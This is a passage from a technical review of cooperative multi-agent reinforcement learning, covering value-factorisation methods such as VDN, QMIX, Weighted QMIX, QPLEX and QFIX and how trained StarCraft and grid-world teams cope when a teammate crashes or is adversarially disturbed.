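Even an agent with no mixing network can learn to avoid A. If its teammate explores at random, playing A earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.3, while playing B or C earns (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4. A looks worse, although it is part of the best joint action. This is called relative overgeneralisation, where an agent prefers an action that does reasonably well with many teammate actions to one that does very well with the right teammate action.

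An agent does better with A than with B only if its teammate plays A more than 37.5% of the time. If both agents start out playing A less often than that, each learns to play A less, which makes A even worse for the other. More exploration doesn't necessarily help, because a teammate that explores at random plays A only a third of the time.

Relative overgeneralisation and QMIX's limited representation are different problems, but they tend to occur in the same kind of game. One remedy is to change the rewards. Hu, Harding and colleagues took a version of the game where the best joint action earns 12 and replaced the −12 penalties with −0.5. QMIX then learned to choose the best joint action. To use this remedy, a designer must know which penalties cause the problem and be able to reduce them without changing the goal.

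### Weighted QMIX

Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's mixing network but changes how much each error counts. Joint actions that might be the best have a weight of 1, and the rest have a smaller weight, α. In the game above, suppose α is 0.1 and only the joint action where both agents play A has full weight. The table with 8 in the corner and −6 elsewhere then has a weighted error of 28.8, while the table with −12 in the corner still has an error of 400.

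In practice, nobody knows in advance which joint action is best, so Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues proposed two ways to choose the weights. The central version gives full weight to a joint action that appears better than the agents' current choice. The optimistic version gives full weight to any joint action whose value Q_tot currently underestimates. Both versions also train a second estimate of the team's value, with no monotonicity constraint. The target uses this second estimate to value the joint action that Q_tot ranks highest at the next step.

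With a small enough α, either weighting provably leads to the best joint action if the agents see the full state and training finds the best possible fit. Neither condition is guaranteed in a StarCraft battle.

They tested Weighted QMIX on a predator-prey game with eight agents, in which the team lost 2 points whenever one agent tried to catch prey alone. QMIX never reached a positive score, while both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the game. Results on SMAC were mixed. In a battle with 24 agents, QMIX failed when the agents explored for longer, while Weighted QMIX won with shorter or longer exploration. In the corridor battle, only QMIX with longer exploration won. Weighted QMIX improved considerably there after a change to its unconstrained network, which suggests that this network had been part of the problem.

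### QPLEX and QFIX

Monotonicity guarantees IGM but is stricter than necessary, because IGM constrains only which joint action is best, not how Q_tot ranks the others. QPLEX and QFIX use this freedom.

Both start from each agent's advantage, which is its utility for an action minus its highest utility:

A_i(τ_i, a_i) = Q_i(τ_i, a_i) − max Q_i(τ_i, a_i′)

The advantage is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for any worse action. The simplest version of QFIX, which *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2026, computes

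Q_tot(τ, a) = w(τ, a) · [ A_1 + … + A_n ] + b(τ)

where w and b are learned networks and w is always positive. If every agent takes its best action, the bracket is 0 and Q_tot equals b. If any agent does something worse, the bracket is negative and Q_tot is lower than b. IGM therefore holds whatever values w takes.

This is enough to represent the game with payoffs 8, −12 and 0. Let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B and C, and let b be 8:

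- If both agents play A, Q_tot is 8.
- If only one plays A, the bracket is −1. With w = 20, Q_tot is 8 − 20 = −12.
- If neither plays A, the bracket is −2. With w = 4, Q_tot is 8 − 8 = 0.

When agent 2 plays B, Q_tot is higher if agent 1 plays B than if it plays A, even though agent 1's utility is higher for A. QMIX cannot represent this reversal.

QPLEX came first and uses a more complicated formula, with separate weights for each agent and additional transformations. In the same game, it learned a value of 8.0 for the best joint action and a value within 0.2 of the reward for every other joint action. But it failed in the predator-prey game that Weighted QMIX solved, so a method that can represent the right values may still not learn them.

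The 2026 paper tested QFIX on SMACv2, a newer version of SMAC that randomizes which types of unit take part. It covered nine scenarios, combining three StarCraft races with teams of 5, 10 or 20 units, with five training runs for each. VDN alone was not competitive, but adding the QFIX layer raised it to about the level of QPLEX, with more stable training. For five Protoss units, the simplest QFIX mixing network had about 20,000 parameters, compared with 38,000 for QMIX and 135,000 for QPLEX. In three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, where agents must divide up tasks and stay out of each other's way, a version of QFIX built on QMIX did best.

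These gains do not show how much the wider range of values helped. In the SMACv2 tests, w depended on the state and the joint action but not on the agents' histories. This version satisfies IGM but cannot represent every function that does. QFIX also performed considerably better when training did not backpropagate the error through the advantages in the added layer, for reasons that are not fully understood.

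Hu, Harding and colleagues found that, with good settings for every method, QPLEX averaged 92.5% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%, both slightly below QMIX's 94.9%. They also found that the monotonicity constraint sped up learning in two methods that did not need it for choosing actions. Their explanation is that SMAC's rewards for damage, kills and victories are easy to divide among the agents, so the constraint excludes few useful solutions and leaves fewer bad ones to search. SMAC may therefore be a poor test of the benefits of removing the constraint.

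### QMIX without the constraint

In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2026), Hu, Cui and colleagues allow negative mixing weights, so the network's structure no longer guarantees IGM. They argue that training restores it as long as the agents mostly take the actions with the highest current estimated value.

Their theory covers a game with a single state and known rewards. Without the constraint, many sets of utilities can fit the rewards perfectly, including some that lead the agents to the wrong joint action. They claim that the wrong ones are saddle points, which training would naturally escape. This cannot be right as stated, because at a saddle point the loss can still fall in some direction. Their loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it cannot fall below zero, and a perfect fit is already at zero. Every perfect fit is therefore a minimum, whether or not it satisfies IGM.

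The experiments are better evidence. In a version of the game with 12 in place of 8, the unconstrained method learned all the rewards correctly and both agents preferred A, while standard QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action as −12. In a harder game, where the best joint action earns 12 and several others earn 10, the unconstrained method found the best one and QMIX chose one that earns 10. The unconstrained method also outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in three difficult SMAC battles and three football tasks, with five runs of each.

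However, the method in those larger tests also differed from QMIX in other ways. It computed its targets from the actions the agents took next instead of the best ones, and it gave the agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Hu, Cui and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the improvement may not come from removing the constraint. In corridor, one of the three battles, Hu, Harding and colleagues had already reached a 100% win rate in 2021 by tuning the settings of standard QMIX.

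## Why do the utilities depend on the teammates seen in training?

Training fits an agent's utilities to the team rewards earned while it acted with particular teammates. The agent's network has no separate part that predicts what those teammates will do, so the utilities come to depend on how they behave. For VDN, an exact formula describes this dependence under some assumptions.

### A formula for VDN's utilities

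Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the formula for an idealised version of VDN. The algorithm starts with a fixed set of data, computes a target y for each joint action and finds the utilities whose sums have the lowest average squared error. It then computes new targets from these utilities and repeats. If every agent sees the state s, each round gives agent i the utility

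Q_i(s, a_i) = E[ y(s, a_i, a_−i) ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[ y(s, a) ] + w_i(s)

where a_−i stands for the teammates' actions. The first term is the average target for action a_i when the teammates act as they did in the data. The second is (n − 1)/n of the average target over all the joint actions in the data. The last term can be any set of numbers that add up to zero across the agents, so it changes neither Q_tot nor any agent's choice.

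The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the data come from a decentralised policy, meaning that the agents choose independently of one another in a given situation, and that every joint action has some chance of occurring. The second is that each agent's observation reveals the state, although different agents may see it in different forms. The utilities are tables, so the result doesn't account for any error a neural network would add.

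The formula takes only a few lines to derive. At the best fit, the average of Q_tot over the cases where agent i took action a_i must equal the average target in those cases, or changing Q_i(a_i) would reduce the error. Because the agents choose independently, the teammates' average utilities are the same whichever action agent i takes. So

E[ y | a_i ] = Q_i(a_i) + the sum of E[ Q_j ] over the teammates j

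Averaging this equation over agent i's own actions shows that the average utilities of all n agents add up to E[y]. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original gives Q_i(a_i) = E[ y | a_i ] − E[y] + E[Q_i]. The data don't determine E[Q_i], which is agent i's share of E[y]. Setting every share to E[y]/n gives the formula, and w_i accounts for unequal shares.

The formula reproduces two earlier results. In the game where only agent 1's work earned a reward, the average reward was 2 when agent 1 worked and 0 when it idled, and the overall average was 1. The formula gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for working and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for idling, which are the values agent 1's utilities settled at. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, the formula gives each agent −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11 for action A. The total when both choose A is therefore −6.22, which matches the −6.2 that VDN learned.

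Wang and colleagues interpret the formula as counterfactual credit, because it compares an action with what the team would have received under its usual behaviour. Difference rewards, an older method, subtract the whole usual amount instead of (n − 1)/n of it. If every joint action earned the same reward, difference rewards would give each agent 0, while VDN would give each agent 1/n of the reward. VDN's shares then add up to the full reward, which matters in Q-learning because the next target is built from them. In both methods, the usual behaviour is that of the teammates in the data.

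Real training breaks both assumptions to some degree. VDN and QMIX learn from a replay buffer, which mixes past episodes from successive versions of the team. If both agents advanced in the older episodes and both retreated in the newer ones, their choices are correlated in the buffer even though they always chose independently. Agents also often see only part of the state, although Wang and colleagues argue that SMAC units see far enough for their histories to nearly reveal it. They show that without either assumption, one round of VDN is as hard as a general class of least-squares problems with no known formula. The utilities then still depend on the data, but in a less simple way.

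Part of the result still holds when agents see only part of the state. If the policies stay fixed and each agent's choice depends only on its own history, then its choice is independent, given that history, of everything its teammates see and do. The difference between its utilities for two actions therefore still equals the difference between the average targets for those actions, which is enough to determine which action the agent prefers. This follows from the derivation above rather than from the published theorem.

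### Hold or Retreat

Suppose two agents simultaneously make a single choice to Hold or Retreat. The team receives 10 if both Hold, −5 if only one does, and 2 if both Retreat. In the training data, each agent Holds 95% of the time, independently of the other.

For either agent, the average reward is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25 for Hold and 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 2 = −4.65 for Retreat. The overall average is 8.555. Subtracting half of that from each action's average reward gives VDN's utilities, which are about 4.97 for Hold and −8.93 for Retreat.

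| Joint action | Share of the data | Reward | VDN's Q_tot |
|---|---|---|---|
| both Hold | 90.25% | 10 | 9.95 |
| one Holds, one Retreats | 9.5% | −5 | −3.96 |
| both Retreat | 0.25% | 2 | −17.86 |

VDN undervalues the joint Retreat by almost 20, but this hardly affects the average error because both agents Retreat only once in 400 games. More data of the same kind would not help, since the formula already assumes unlimited data.

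If the agent's new partner always Retreats, the agent still Holds, because it has stopped learning and its utilities are still 4.97 for Hold and −8.93 for Retreat. The team gets −5, although it would have earned 2 if the agent had Retreated. If the agent's training partners had Held with probability p, the average reward would have been 15p − 5 for Hold and 2 − 7p for Retreat. The agent would have preferred Retreat only if p had been below 7/22, or about 32%.

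Holding was the right choice with the partner the agent trained with. Even a Q_tot that matched every reward in the table would rank the joint Hold first, and IGM would require each agent's utility to be highest for Hold. A better estimate of the joint Retreat would therefore not have changed the agent's behaviour with the new partner.

The same averaging causes relative overgeneralisation, where an agent learns to avoid an action that needs a partner. Here, the agent instead keeps choosing such an action because its training partner nearly always cooperated.

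In games with more than one step, teammates also affect the utilities through the target, which assumes that every teammate will take its highest-ranked action at the next step. A soldier may learn to leave cover because a teammate reliably provides covering fire a moment later. If a stranger takes that teammate's place, the soldier's utility for leaving cover still includes the value of the covering fire.

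### QMIX averages over the same teammates

The theorem covers only VDN, and Wang and colleagues leave the monotonic functions used by QMIX to future work. The way QMIX trains suggests that it has the same problem, because, like VDN, it minimizes a squared error over stored experience. Rashid and colleagues point out in their paper on Weighted QMIX that sampling this experience uniformly weights each joint action by how often the team took it.

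Hold or Retreat is small enough to work out QMIX's best fit directly. If both agents' utilities are higher for Hold, Q_tot cannot be higher for a joint Retreat than for a single Retreat. The best compromise gives both cases their weighted average:

(0.095 × (−5) + 0.0025 × 2) / 0.0975 = −4.82

The joint Hold gets its correct value of 10. Any fit that ranks Retreat first for either agent is much worse, because it gives the wrong value to the joint Hold, which makes up most of the data. So although QMIX values the joint Retreat at −4.82, much closer to the true value than VDN's −17.86, its agent still Holds when the partner always Retreats.

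During training, QMIX's hypernetworks receive the full state, which can show that a teammate has stopped moving. This information reaches the agents only through updates to their networks, which stop when training ends.

Keeping the mixing network after training wouldn't help, because monotonicity prevents it from reversing an agent's ranking of its actions. The network could lower its estimate of the team's future reward after a teammate broke down, but an agent would choose a different action only if its own utilities changed.

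### What a recurrent network could learn

An agent's history can change its utilities during an episode, so an agent that has seen its partner choose Retreat could in principle start to rank Retreat first.

Suppose the agents play Hold or Retreat many times and see each other's past choices. If the training partner Holds 95% of the time in every round, independently of earlier rounds, the chance that it Retreats in three given consecutive rounds is 1 in 8,000. Even after three Retreats, it will Hold in the next round with probability 95%, so the agent should Hold too. An agent trained with this partner learns to ignore a partner's lapses, which is a mistake when a new partner has stopped Holding altogether.

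With more varied partners in training, an agent with the same memory could learn to respond to its partner's earlier choices. Suppose that in 10% of training episodes the partner Retreats 95% of the time instead. If the partner's first choice is Retreat, the chance that it Holds next is 34%, just above the 32% below which the agent should Retreat. After two Retreats the chance is 7%, so the agent should Retreat. VDN's utilities would rank the actions this way if they were tables fitted to enough data from fixed policies.

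A real network also produces utilities for histories that did not occur in training. These may be sensible, since the network generalizes from similar histories, but they were not checked during training.

### How often exploration produces a different teammate

VDN and QMIX agents see some unusual behaviour in training because each agent explores by taking a random action with probability ε (called ε-greedy exploration). *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2023) reports that in a popular implementation of QMIX, ε starts at 1 and falls steadily to a fixed final value.

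Suppose a teammate chooses at random on 5% of steps. The probability that it makes ten random choices in a row is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10^13. A training run of ten million steps would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a sequence for that teammate. Ten random choices may not resemble any particular fault, so exploration would produce ten Retreats in a row, or ten steps of standing still, even more rarely.

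Early in training, when ε is close to 1, long random sequences are common. But the other agents are also acting randomly then, so the data contain little information about how a competent team should respond. It would be more useful to see a particular agent act randomly for ten steps while all the others follow their utilities. With two agents, this is most likely when ε is 0.5, but the probability is still only about 1 in a million. With five agents, the best value of ε is 0.2, and the probability is about 1 in 73 billion. The early episodes are also eventually dropped, because the buffer keeps only recent experience. *Exploiting Semantic Epsilon Greedy Exploration Strategy in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes QMIX sampling uniformly from this recent experience.

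These figures are for long runs of random choices, but some disruptions don't require a long run. In StarCraft, one bad move can get a unit killed, and the others then fight on without it, so QMIX agents have some experience of missing teammates. They have much less experience of a living teammate that consistently acts differently from the teammates they trained with.

Raising ε would produce more variety, but it can also make QMIX learn a worse policy. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a family of one-step games that a monotonic function cannot represent. In one of these games, the best joint action earns 10.4 and several safer ones earn 10. When every joint action is equally common in the data, QMIX chooses one that earns 10. For two agents with three actions each, the theorem covers cases where the best joint action earns up to 50% more than the safe ones.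 A higher ε can make this failure more likely because it gives more weight to joint actions that lower QMIX's estimate of the best one.

Mahajan and colleagues also argue that ε-greedy agents cannot commit to exploring an unusual plan for many steps. Their method, MAVEN, draws a random variable at the start of each episode and gives it to all the agents, whose utilities depend on it. The team can then try a different joint behaviour for the whole episode. In a ten-step game, QMIX got stuck at a payoff of 10, while MAVEN found the best policy, with a payoff of 13. But MAVEN's agents change their behaviour together, so each agent still gets little practice with a teammate that changes when the others do not.

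The theorem doesn't mean that more exploration always hurts. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the final value of ε let both VDN and QMIX succeed in two very hard SMAC battles, which almost all existing methods fail to win within two million steps. They tested whether the teams learned to win, and did not pair the agents with unfamiliar partners.

### When broader data make the values diverge

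A designer could also add variety by training on data that other policies collected, but VDN can diverge on such data. Wang and colleagues built a game in which VDN's values grow without limit when the data come from agents that act uniformly at random. Those agents choose independently, so the data are decentralised and the formula applies exactly. The divergence therefore does not come from correlated choices.

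The game has two agents, two states and two actions, here called Stay and Leave. In the good state, the team receives a reward of 1 if both agents choose Stay and 0 otherwise. The team remains in the good state unless both agents choose Leave, which moves it permanently to a bad state where it earns nothing. The best policy is for both agents to always choose Stay.

Let V be VDN's current estimate of the best value in the good state, and suppose the bad state is already correctly valued at 0. The future part of the target is then γV for three of the joint actions and 0 when both agents Leave. A sum cannot represent this pattern. The best fit gives the future part of the joint Stay a value of 1.25γV, which is 25% too high. Including the reward, each round changes the estimate to

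V ← 1.25γV + 0.75

If γ is above 0.8, the 25% overestimate outweighs the discount and V grows forever. With γ = 0.9, the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but an estimate that starts at 10 becomes 12 after one round. Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge whatever their starting point, and a neural-network version of VDN also diverged in their experiment. They chose the game to show that divergence can happen, so their result is little evidence of how often it does.

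Data closer to the team's own behaviour made VDN stable in the same game. Wang and colleagues prove that if the best policy is unique and ε is small enough, VDN has at least one stable set of values that leads to that policy, but they don't guarantee that training will reach these values from every starting point. They also prove that a method able to represent every function that satisfies IGM converges to the correct values if the data include every joint action and each observation reveals the state.

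They then trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on fixed data from nine SMAC battles, collected during the training of other VDN teams, and added the full state to each agent's observation. VDN performed poorly, while QTRAN and QPLEX did well. Together, these results suggest a trade-off for VDN, in which data from the team's own behaviour help keep its values stable but contain little about how to play with anyone else.

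Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) found the opposite ranking in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In training on fixed expert data from a task called 2ant, VDN's values stayed stable, while those of a monotonic mixing network like QMIX's grew exponentially. The two findings are compatible because expert data cover a narrow range of good behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues observed divergence with uniformly random actions. Lee and colleagues also trained separate policy networks alongside the values, which standard QMIX does not do.

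The paper attributes the divergence to the mixing network multiplying the agents' errors. It derives the condition that, for divergence, γ times the size of the network's derivatives must exceed 1. Taken literally, this condition doesn't separate the two methods. For two agents, the derivatives of VDN's sum are both 1, which gives a size of √2, so VDN should also diverge whenever γ is above 0.71. The experiment is better evidence than the condition, and rescaling the values did control the growth.

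Lee and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when the learned policies chose actions slightly outside the range in the data. A small change by one agent can create a joint behaviour that the data never contained, even if each agent's action looks plausible on its own. In their experiments the change came from the training method, but a faulty or unfamiliar teammate can also create joint behaviour missing from the data.

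## What happens when a teammate fails or is attacked?

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, trained two QMIX agents to touch two buttons on a 10 × 10 grid within 20 steps. The agents start at fixed positions. The team loses a point at each step and earns 5 for each button, and the game ends once the agents have touched both. The trained agents could complete the task, each taking the button nearer to it. The researchers then made one agent stand still for the whole game. The other took the shortest path to its own button and touched it, then wandered until time ran out without touching the second button.

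Each agent sees only its own position, so the working agent could not see that its partner had stopped. It could still have finished the task by always walking on to the second button after touching its own. This would not have lowered its reward, since each step loses a point whether or not the agent moves. But training gave it little reason to walk on. In a normal game, the partner soon touches the other button whatever the agent does, so once the agent has touched its own button, every action earns about the same reward. An agent trained with occasional crashes did walk on, and finished the task alone. It could not see the crash either, so it presumably walks on in every game.

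Zhao and colleagues show the agents' paths on a single layout, so the example illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

### Lost contribution and failed adaptation

A broken teammate can lower a team's result in two ways. The team loses the work the teammate would have done (lost contribution), and the other agents may keep doing things that made sense only when that teammate was working (failed adaptation). The best result the other agents could achieve with the broken teammate separates the two losses. Lost contribution is the team's normal result minus this best result, and failed adaptation is this best result minus the team's actual result.

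In Hold or Retreat, a partner that always Retreats lowers the team's reward from 10 to −5, although the team could still have earned 2 if the other agent had adapted. Of the 15 points lost, 8 are due to lost contribution and 7 to failed adaptation. In the two-button task, lost contribution accounts only for the few extra steps one agent needs to reach both buttons, and the rest of the loss is due to failed adaptation.

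The best result assumes that the other agents know about the fault, which is often unrealistic. If faults are rare and invisible, an agent in Hold or Retreat should still Hold and accept the occasional loss. The two-button task is unusual because the same behaviour works well with either kind of partner.

A broken agent can also do more harm than a missing one. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of three predators whose middle member relays messages between the other two. When it fails, the other two lose contact with each other, and meaningless readings from the failed agent still enter the networks. Standard VDN and QMIX agents don't exchange messages, but they often observe their teammates, so a teammate's odd behavior can give them unfamiliar input.

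### StarCraft units that act at random

Zhao and colleagues also trained QMIX teams in four StarCraft battles. At the start of each test battle, every allied unit had the same chance of crashing, called the crash rate. A crashed unit took random actions until the battle ended.

Two of the battles are standard SMAC maps. The researchers designed the other two. One pits eight Marines against five Zealots, and the other pits eight Stalkers against three Stalkers and five Zealots. The researchers made the allied team stronger than necessary in both, so that a crash would not change the difficulty much.

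They compared ordinary QMIX with teams that met crashes in training. A part of the training program called the coach sets the crash rate, α, and changes it according to how well the team is doing:

- If the team's performance reaches a threshold, α rises to α + ρ(1 − α).
- Otherwise, α falls to α − ρα.

ρ sets the size of each change. With α = 10% and ρ = 0.003, a success raises the rate to 10.27%, while a failure lowers it to 9.97%. The rate stays near 10% only if the team reaches the threshold about one time in ten, so if the team keeps succeeding, it soon trains with many more crashes. The coach also discards draws in which the number of crashed agents exceeds α times the size of the team.

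The table gives average win rates over five training runs, with 128 test battles for each trained team.

| Battle | Training | 1% crash rate | 5% | 10% | Estimate for battles with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | QMIX | 67.0% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 24–32% |
| | QMIX with coach | 88.6% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 47–55% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. the same | QMIX | 85.3% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 7–13% |
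| | QMIX with coach | 88.0% | 67.0% | 51.7% | 19–25% |
| 8 Marines v. 5 Zealots | QMIX | 94.1% | 82.3% | 71.6% | 50–55% |
| | QMIX with coach | 94.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 67–72% |
| 8 Stalkers v. 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | QMIX | 88.6% | 75.8% | 68.6% | 48–54% |
| | QMIX with coach | 93.9% | 84.5% | 71.3% | 50–55% |

The last column is an estimate from the published win rates. At a crash rate of 10%, a team of eight has no crash in 0.9^8 = 43% of battles. Even if the Marines won all of these, they would need to win about half of the battles with crashes to reach 71.6% overall. The estimates are ranges because Zhao and colleagues did not report win rates without crashes. The ranges do not include the variation between training runs, which was often larger than the differences in the table.

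In the even battle between mixed armies, ordinary QMIX won about one battle in ten when at least one unit crashed. When its army was stronger than the enemy's, it won about half. This suggests that losing a unit's contribution matters a great deal when the armies are equal, because the team needs every unit.

The clearest evidence of failed adaptation comes from the battles with eight Marines. At a crash rate of 1%, 92% of battles had no crash, and teams with and without the coach did equally well. In battles with a crash, the coached teams won roughly 17 percentage points more often, although they had lost just as many units. Better behaviour by the remaining Marines could therefore recover at least that much of the win rate.

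The results for three Stalkers against five Zealots are harder to interpret. At the 1% crash rate, only 3% of those battles had a crash, yet the coach raised the win rate from 67.0% to 88.6%. Most of that gain must come from better play when every unit was working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harder training problem pushes the agents to learn better policies.

In the battle with eight Stalkers, ordinary QMIX learned to attack continuously, which was enough to win when every unit worked. With the coach, some Stalkers lured the Zealots away, alternately shooting and stepping back, while the others concentrated on the enemy Stalkers. This is a different learned team formation, although the paper describes it only from selected battles. In another example, a Marine stopped acting sensibly when the Marine next to it was acting at random. Coached Marines avoided this, perhaps because they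 were used to odd behaviour.

Simpler schemes gave part of the benefit. For three Stalkers tested at a 10% crash rate, training at that fixed rate raised the win rate from 56.9% to 74.8%, close to the coach's 79.2%. But training at a fixed 1% rate made the eight Marines perform worse at every crash rate tested. The coach also had two extra settings, which Zhao and colleagues chose by trying several values. With the highest threshold they tried, the coached Stalkers won only 67.0% of the time, less than with any of the fixed rates.

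### One Stalker out of five

An attacker can also make a teammate fail. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested a QMIX team in the SMAC battle 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots face an identical army. They took control of one Stalker and left the other four units with their trained policies. Each result below comes from 500 battles, and the maximum reward for a team is about 20.

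| How the Stalker chose its actions | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 99.8% | 20.00 |
| At random | 3.4% | 11.10 |
| The action with its lowest utility | 1.0% | 10.52 |
| The action with the lowest Q_tot | 1.4% | 10.58 |
| A policy trained to reduce the team's reward | 0% | 9.39 |

Lin and colleagues then altered the Stalker's observations without changing its policy. Their method picked an action that would hurt the team, then changed the readings so that the Stalker would choose it. The changes across all 96 readings added up to 8.3 on average, and each reading could range from −1 to 1. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, so altering the observations did almost as much damage as controlling the Stalker directly.

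The harmful Stalker mostly did very little. When it took the action with its lowest utility, it walked out of the enemies' sight and stayed there until the rest of its team had died. Under the policy trained to reduce the reward, it also hid at first, approached the enemy only once the battle was nearly lost, and occasionally lured teammates away.

For most of the battle, then, four units fought five. The team may have lost because four units were too weak to win, or because those four kept fighting as if the Stalker were beside them. Lin and colleagues did not test the team with the Stalker absent, or train another team to fight beside a hiding Stalker, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Random actions were almost as damaging as deliberate sabotage, so the team had little margin for even an accidental fault.

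Later work found similar weaknesses. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disturbed one Stalker's observations in the same battle and found large drops in QMIX's reward and win rate, averaged over ten random seeds. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested QMIX and MAPPO with disturbed observations, rewards and actions. Both were weak in all three tests, although MAPPO did somewhat better with disturbed observations.

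### Choosing the agent that matters most

*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) searched at every step for the one or two agents whose mistakes would hurt the team most, whereas Lin and colleagues chose the agent to attack in advance. Zhou and Liu then changed each reading in those agents' observations by at most 0.1 to push the agents towards harmful actions. They tested QMIX and VDN in battles against equal or similar armies, running 32 battles for each result.

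| SMAC battle | Allied units | Method | No agents disturbed | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 Marines | QMIX | 97% | 84% | 29% |
| | | VDN | 100% | 68% | 6% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | QMIX | 97% | 52% | 10% |
| | | VDN | 90% | 52% | 6% |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | QMIX | 90% | 32% | 0% |
| | | VDN | 84% | 6% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | QMIX | 90% | 35% | 6% |

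VDN was not tested on 3s6z because it performed too poorly there even without disturbance. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou and Liu also disturbed four, six or all eight agents on 3s5z, and neither method won a battle.

Random changes of the same maximum size had little effect. On 3s5z, QMIX won 94% of battles with one or two agents disturbed this way, slightly more than with none. Random sensor noise is therefore a much milder test than changes chosen to cause harm. It is also much milder than the random actions in Lin and colleagues' test, because a slightly wrong reading often leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

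VDN usually lost more battles than QMIX, but a win rate near 50% measured over only 32 battles has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Zhou and Liu do not report how many teams they trained with each method. The 26-point gap on 3s5z with one agent disturbed is fairly large, but the two methods were equal on 2s3z.

Zhou and Liu also compared two ways of finding the most harmful actions, which tests the attack rather than the team's robustness. Both ways need an estimate of how each joint action would affect the team. Zhou and Liu normally trained a separate network for this, using battles that included exploratory actions, but they also tried each team's own Q_tot. On 2s3z with one agent disturbed, VDN won 87% of battles when they used its own Q_tot to choose the disturbance, compared with 52% when they used the separate network.

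The VDN team was the same in both cases, so the higher win rate means that the disturbance was weaker. It was weaker because VDN's Q_tot was a poor guide to the most damaging mistakes. QMIX's Q_tot was as effective as the separate network on 2s3z but less effective on 3s5z. Training fits Q_tot mainly to the team's usual behaviour, so there is little reason to expect accurate values for a teammate's worst mistakes.

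### How to tell the two losses apart

In Zhou and Liu's tests, different agents could be disturbed at each step, so there was no single faulty teammate for the others to adapt to. The tests measure how much damage a few well-timed mistakes can do, but provide little evidence of how a team would respond to a lasting breakdown.

Removing the faulty agent entirely would be a useful comparison for Lin and colleagues' test. If the four remaining units did better alone than with a misbehaving Stalker, the Stalker must have disrupted them. But this would not isolate the effect of losing the Stalker's contribution, because the other four would be using policies they learned in a team of five.

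A better comparison uses a second team that trained with the fault. Both teams lose the same agent in testing, so a difference in their results shows how much the remaining agents could help by behaving better. This difference is a minimum estimate of the loss from failed adaptation, since the second team may not have learned the best response either. The teams should also do equally well without the fault, as the teams of eight Marines nearly did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Otherwise the second team may simply be better at the game.

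A researcher can also design a task that the remaining agents can clearly finish on their own, like the two-button task. Adding extra units in StarCraft is a less certain way to ensure this. Even with the coach, the eight Marines won only about 70% of battles with a crash, and it is unclear whether they lost the rest because they lacked firepower or because they still had more to learn.

### Putting the agent back

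Another approach is to stop the disturbance and see whether the team recovers. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did this in some of its 82,620 experiments, which covered 18 simulated tasks involving robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic and electricity networks.

The researchers measured robustness by the reward a team earned while a disturbance continued. To measure resilience, they let the disturbance push the team into an unusual state, then started a new episode from that state with the disturbance gone. All the agents work again in the new episode, so a poor result cannot be due to a missing teammate. Resilience is therefore the closest available test of the effect of a broken arrangement alone. It still does not fully isolate failed adaptation, because the new starting state may be harder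 even for a perfect team.

Li and colleagues found that a team can have one of these qualities without the other. In one task, two quadrotors reached a shared goal with only minor collisions when there were more and larger obstacles than usual. But when they started from a disturbed state closer to the goal than in normal episodes, one accelerated too quickly, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to hold their position. In another task, two quadrotors with separate goals could not hold their positions during a disturbance but recovered well once it stopped.

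These tasks are closer to spatial formations than most StarCraft tests are. But the designers set the quadrotors' target positions, whereas the blockers and pursuer in Tag settled on an arrangement themselves.

Across the 18 tasks, teams that performed better under normal conditions also tended to cope better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. How well a team coped with a small disturbance to every agent also poorly predicted how well it coped with a larger disturbance to one. Li and colleagues call these two abilities uncorrelated, but their statistical test shows only that the correlations differ, not that they are zero. A team that tolerates slight noise in every agent's sensors could still fail badly when one teammate breaks.

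The study tested MAPPO and two other policy-gradient methods, but not VDN or QMIX, because many of the tasks require continuous actions, such as the exact thrust of a rotor. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. Research on malfunctioning teammates is also at an early stage. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes agent malfunction as critical in practice but underexplored in theory.

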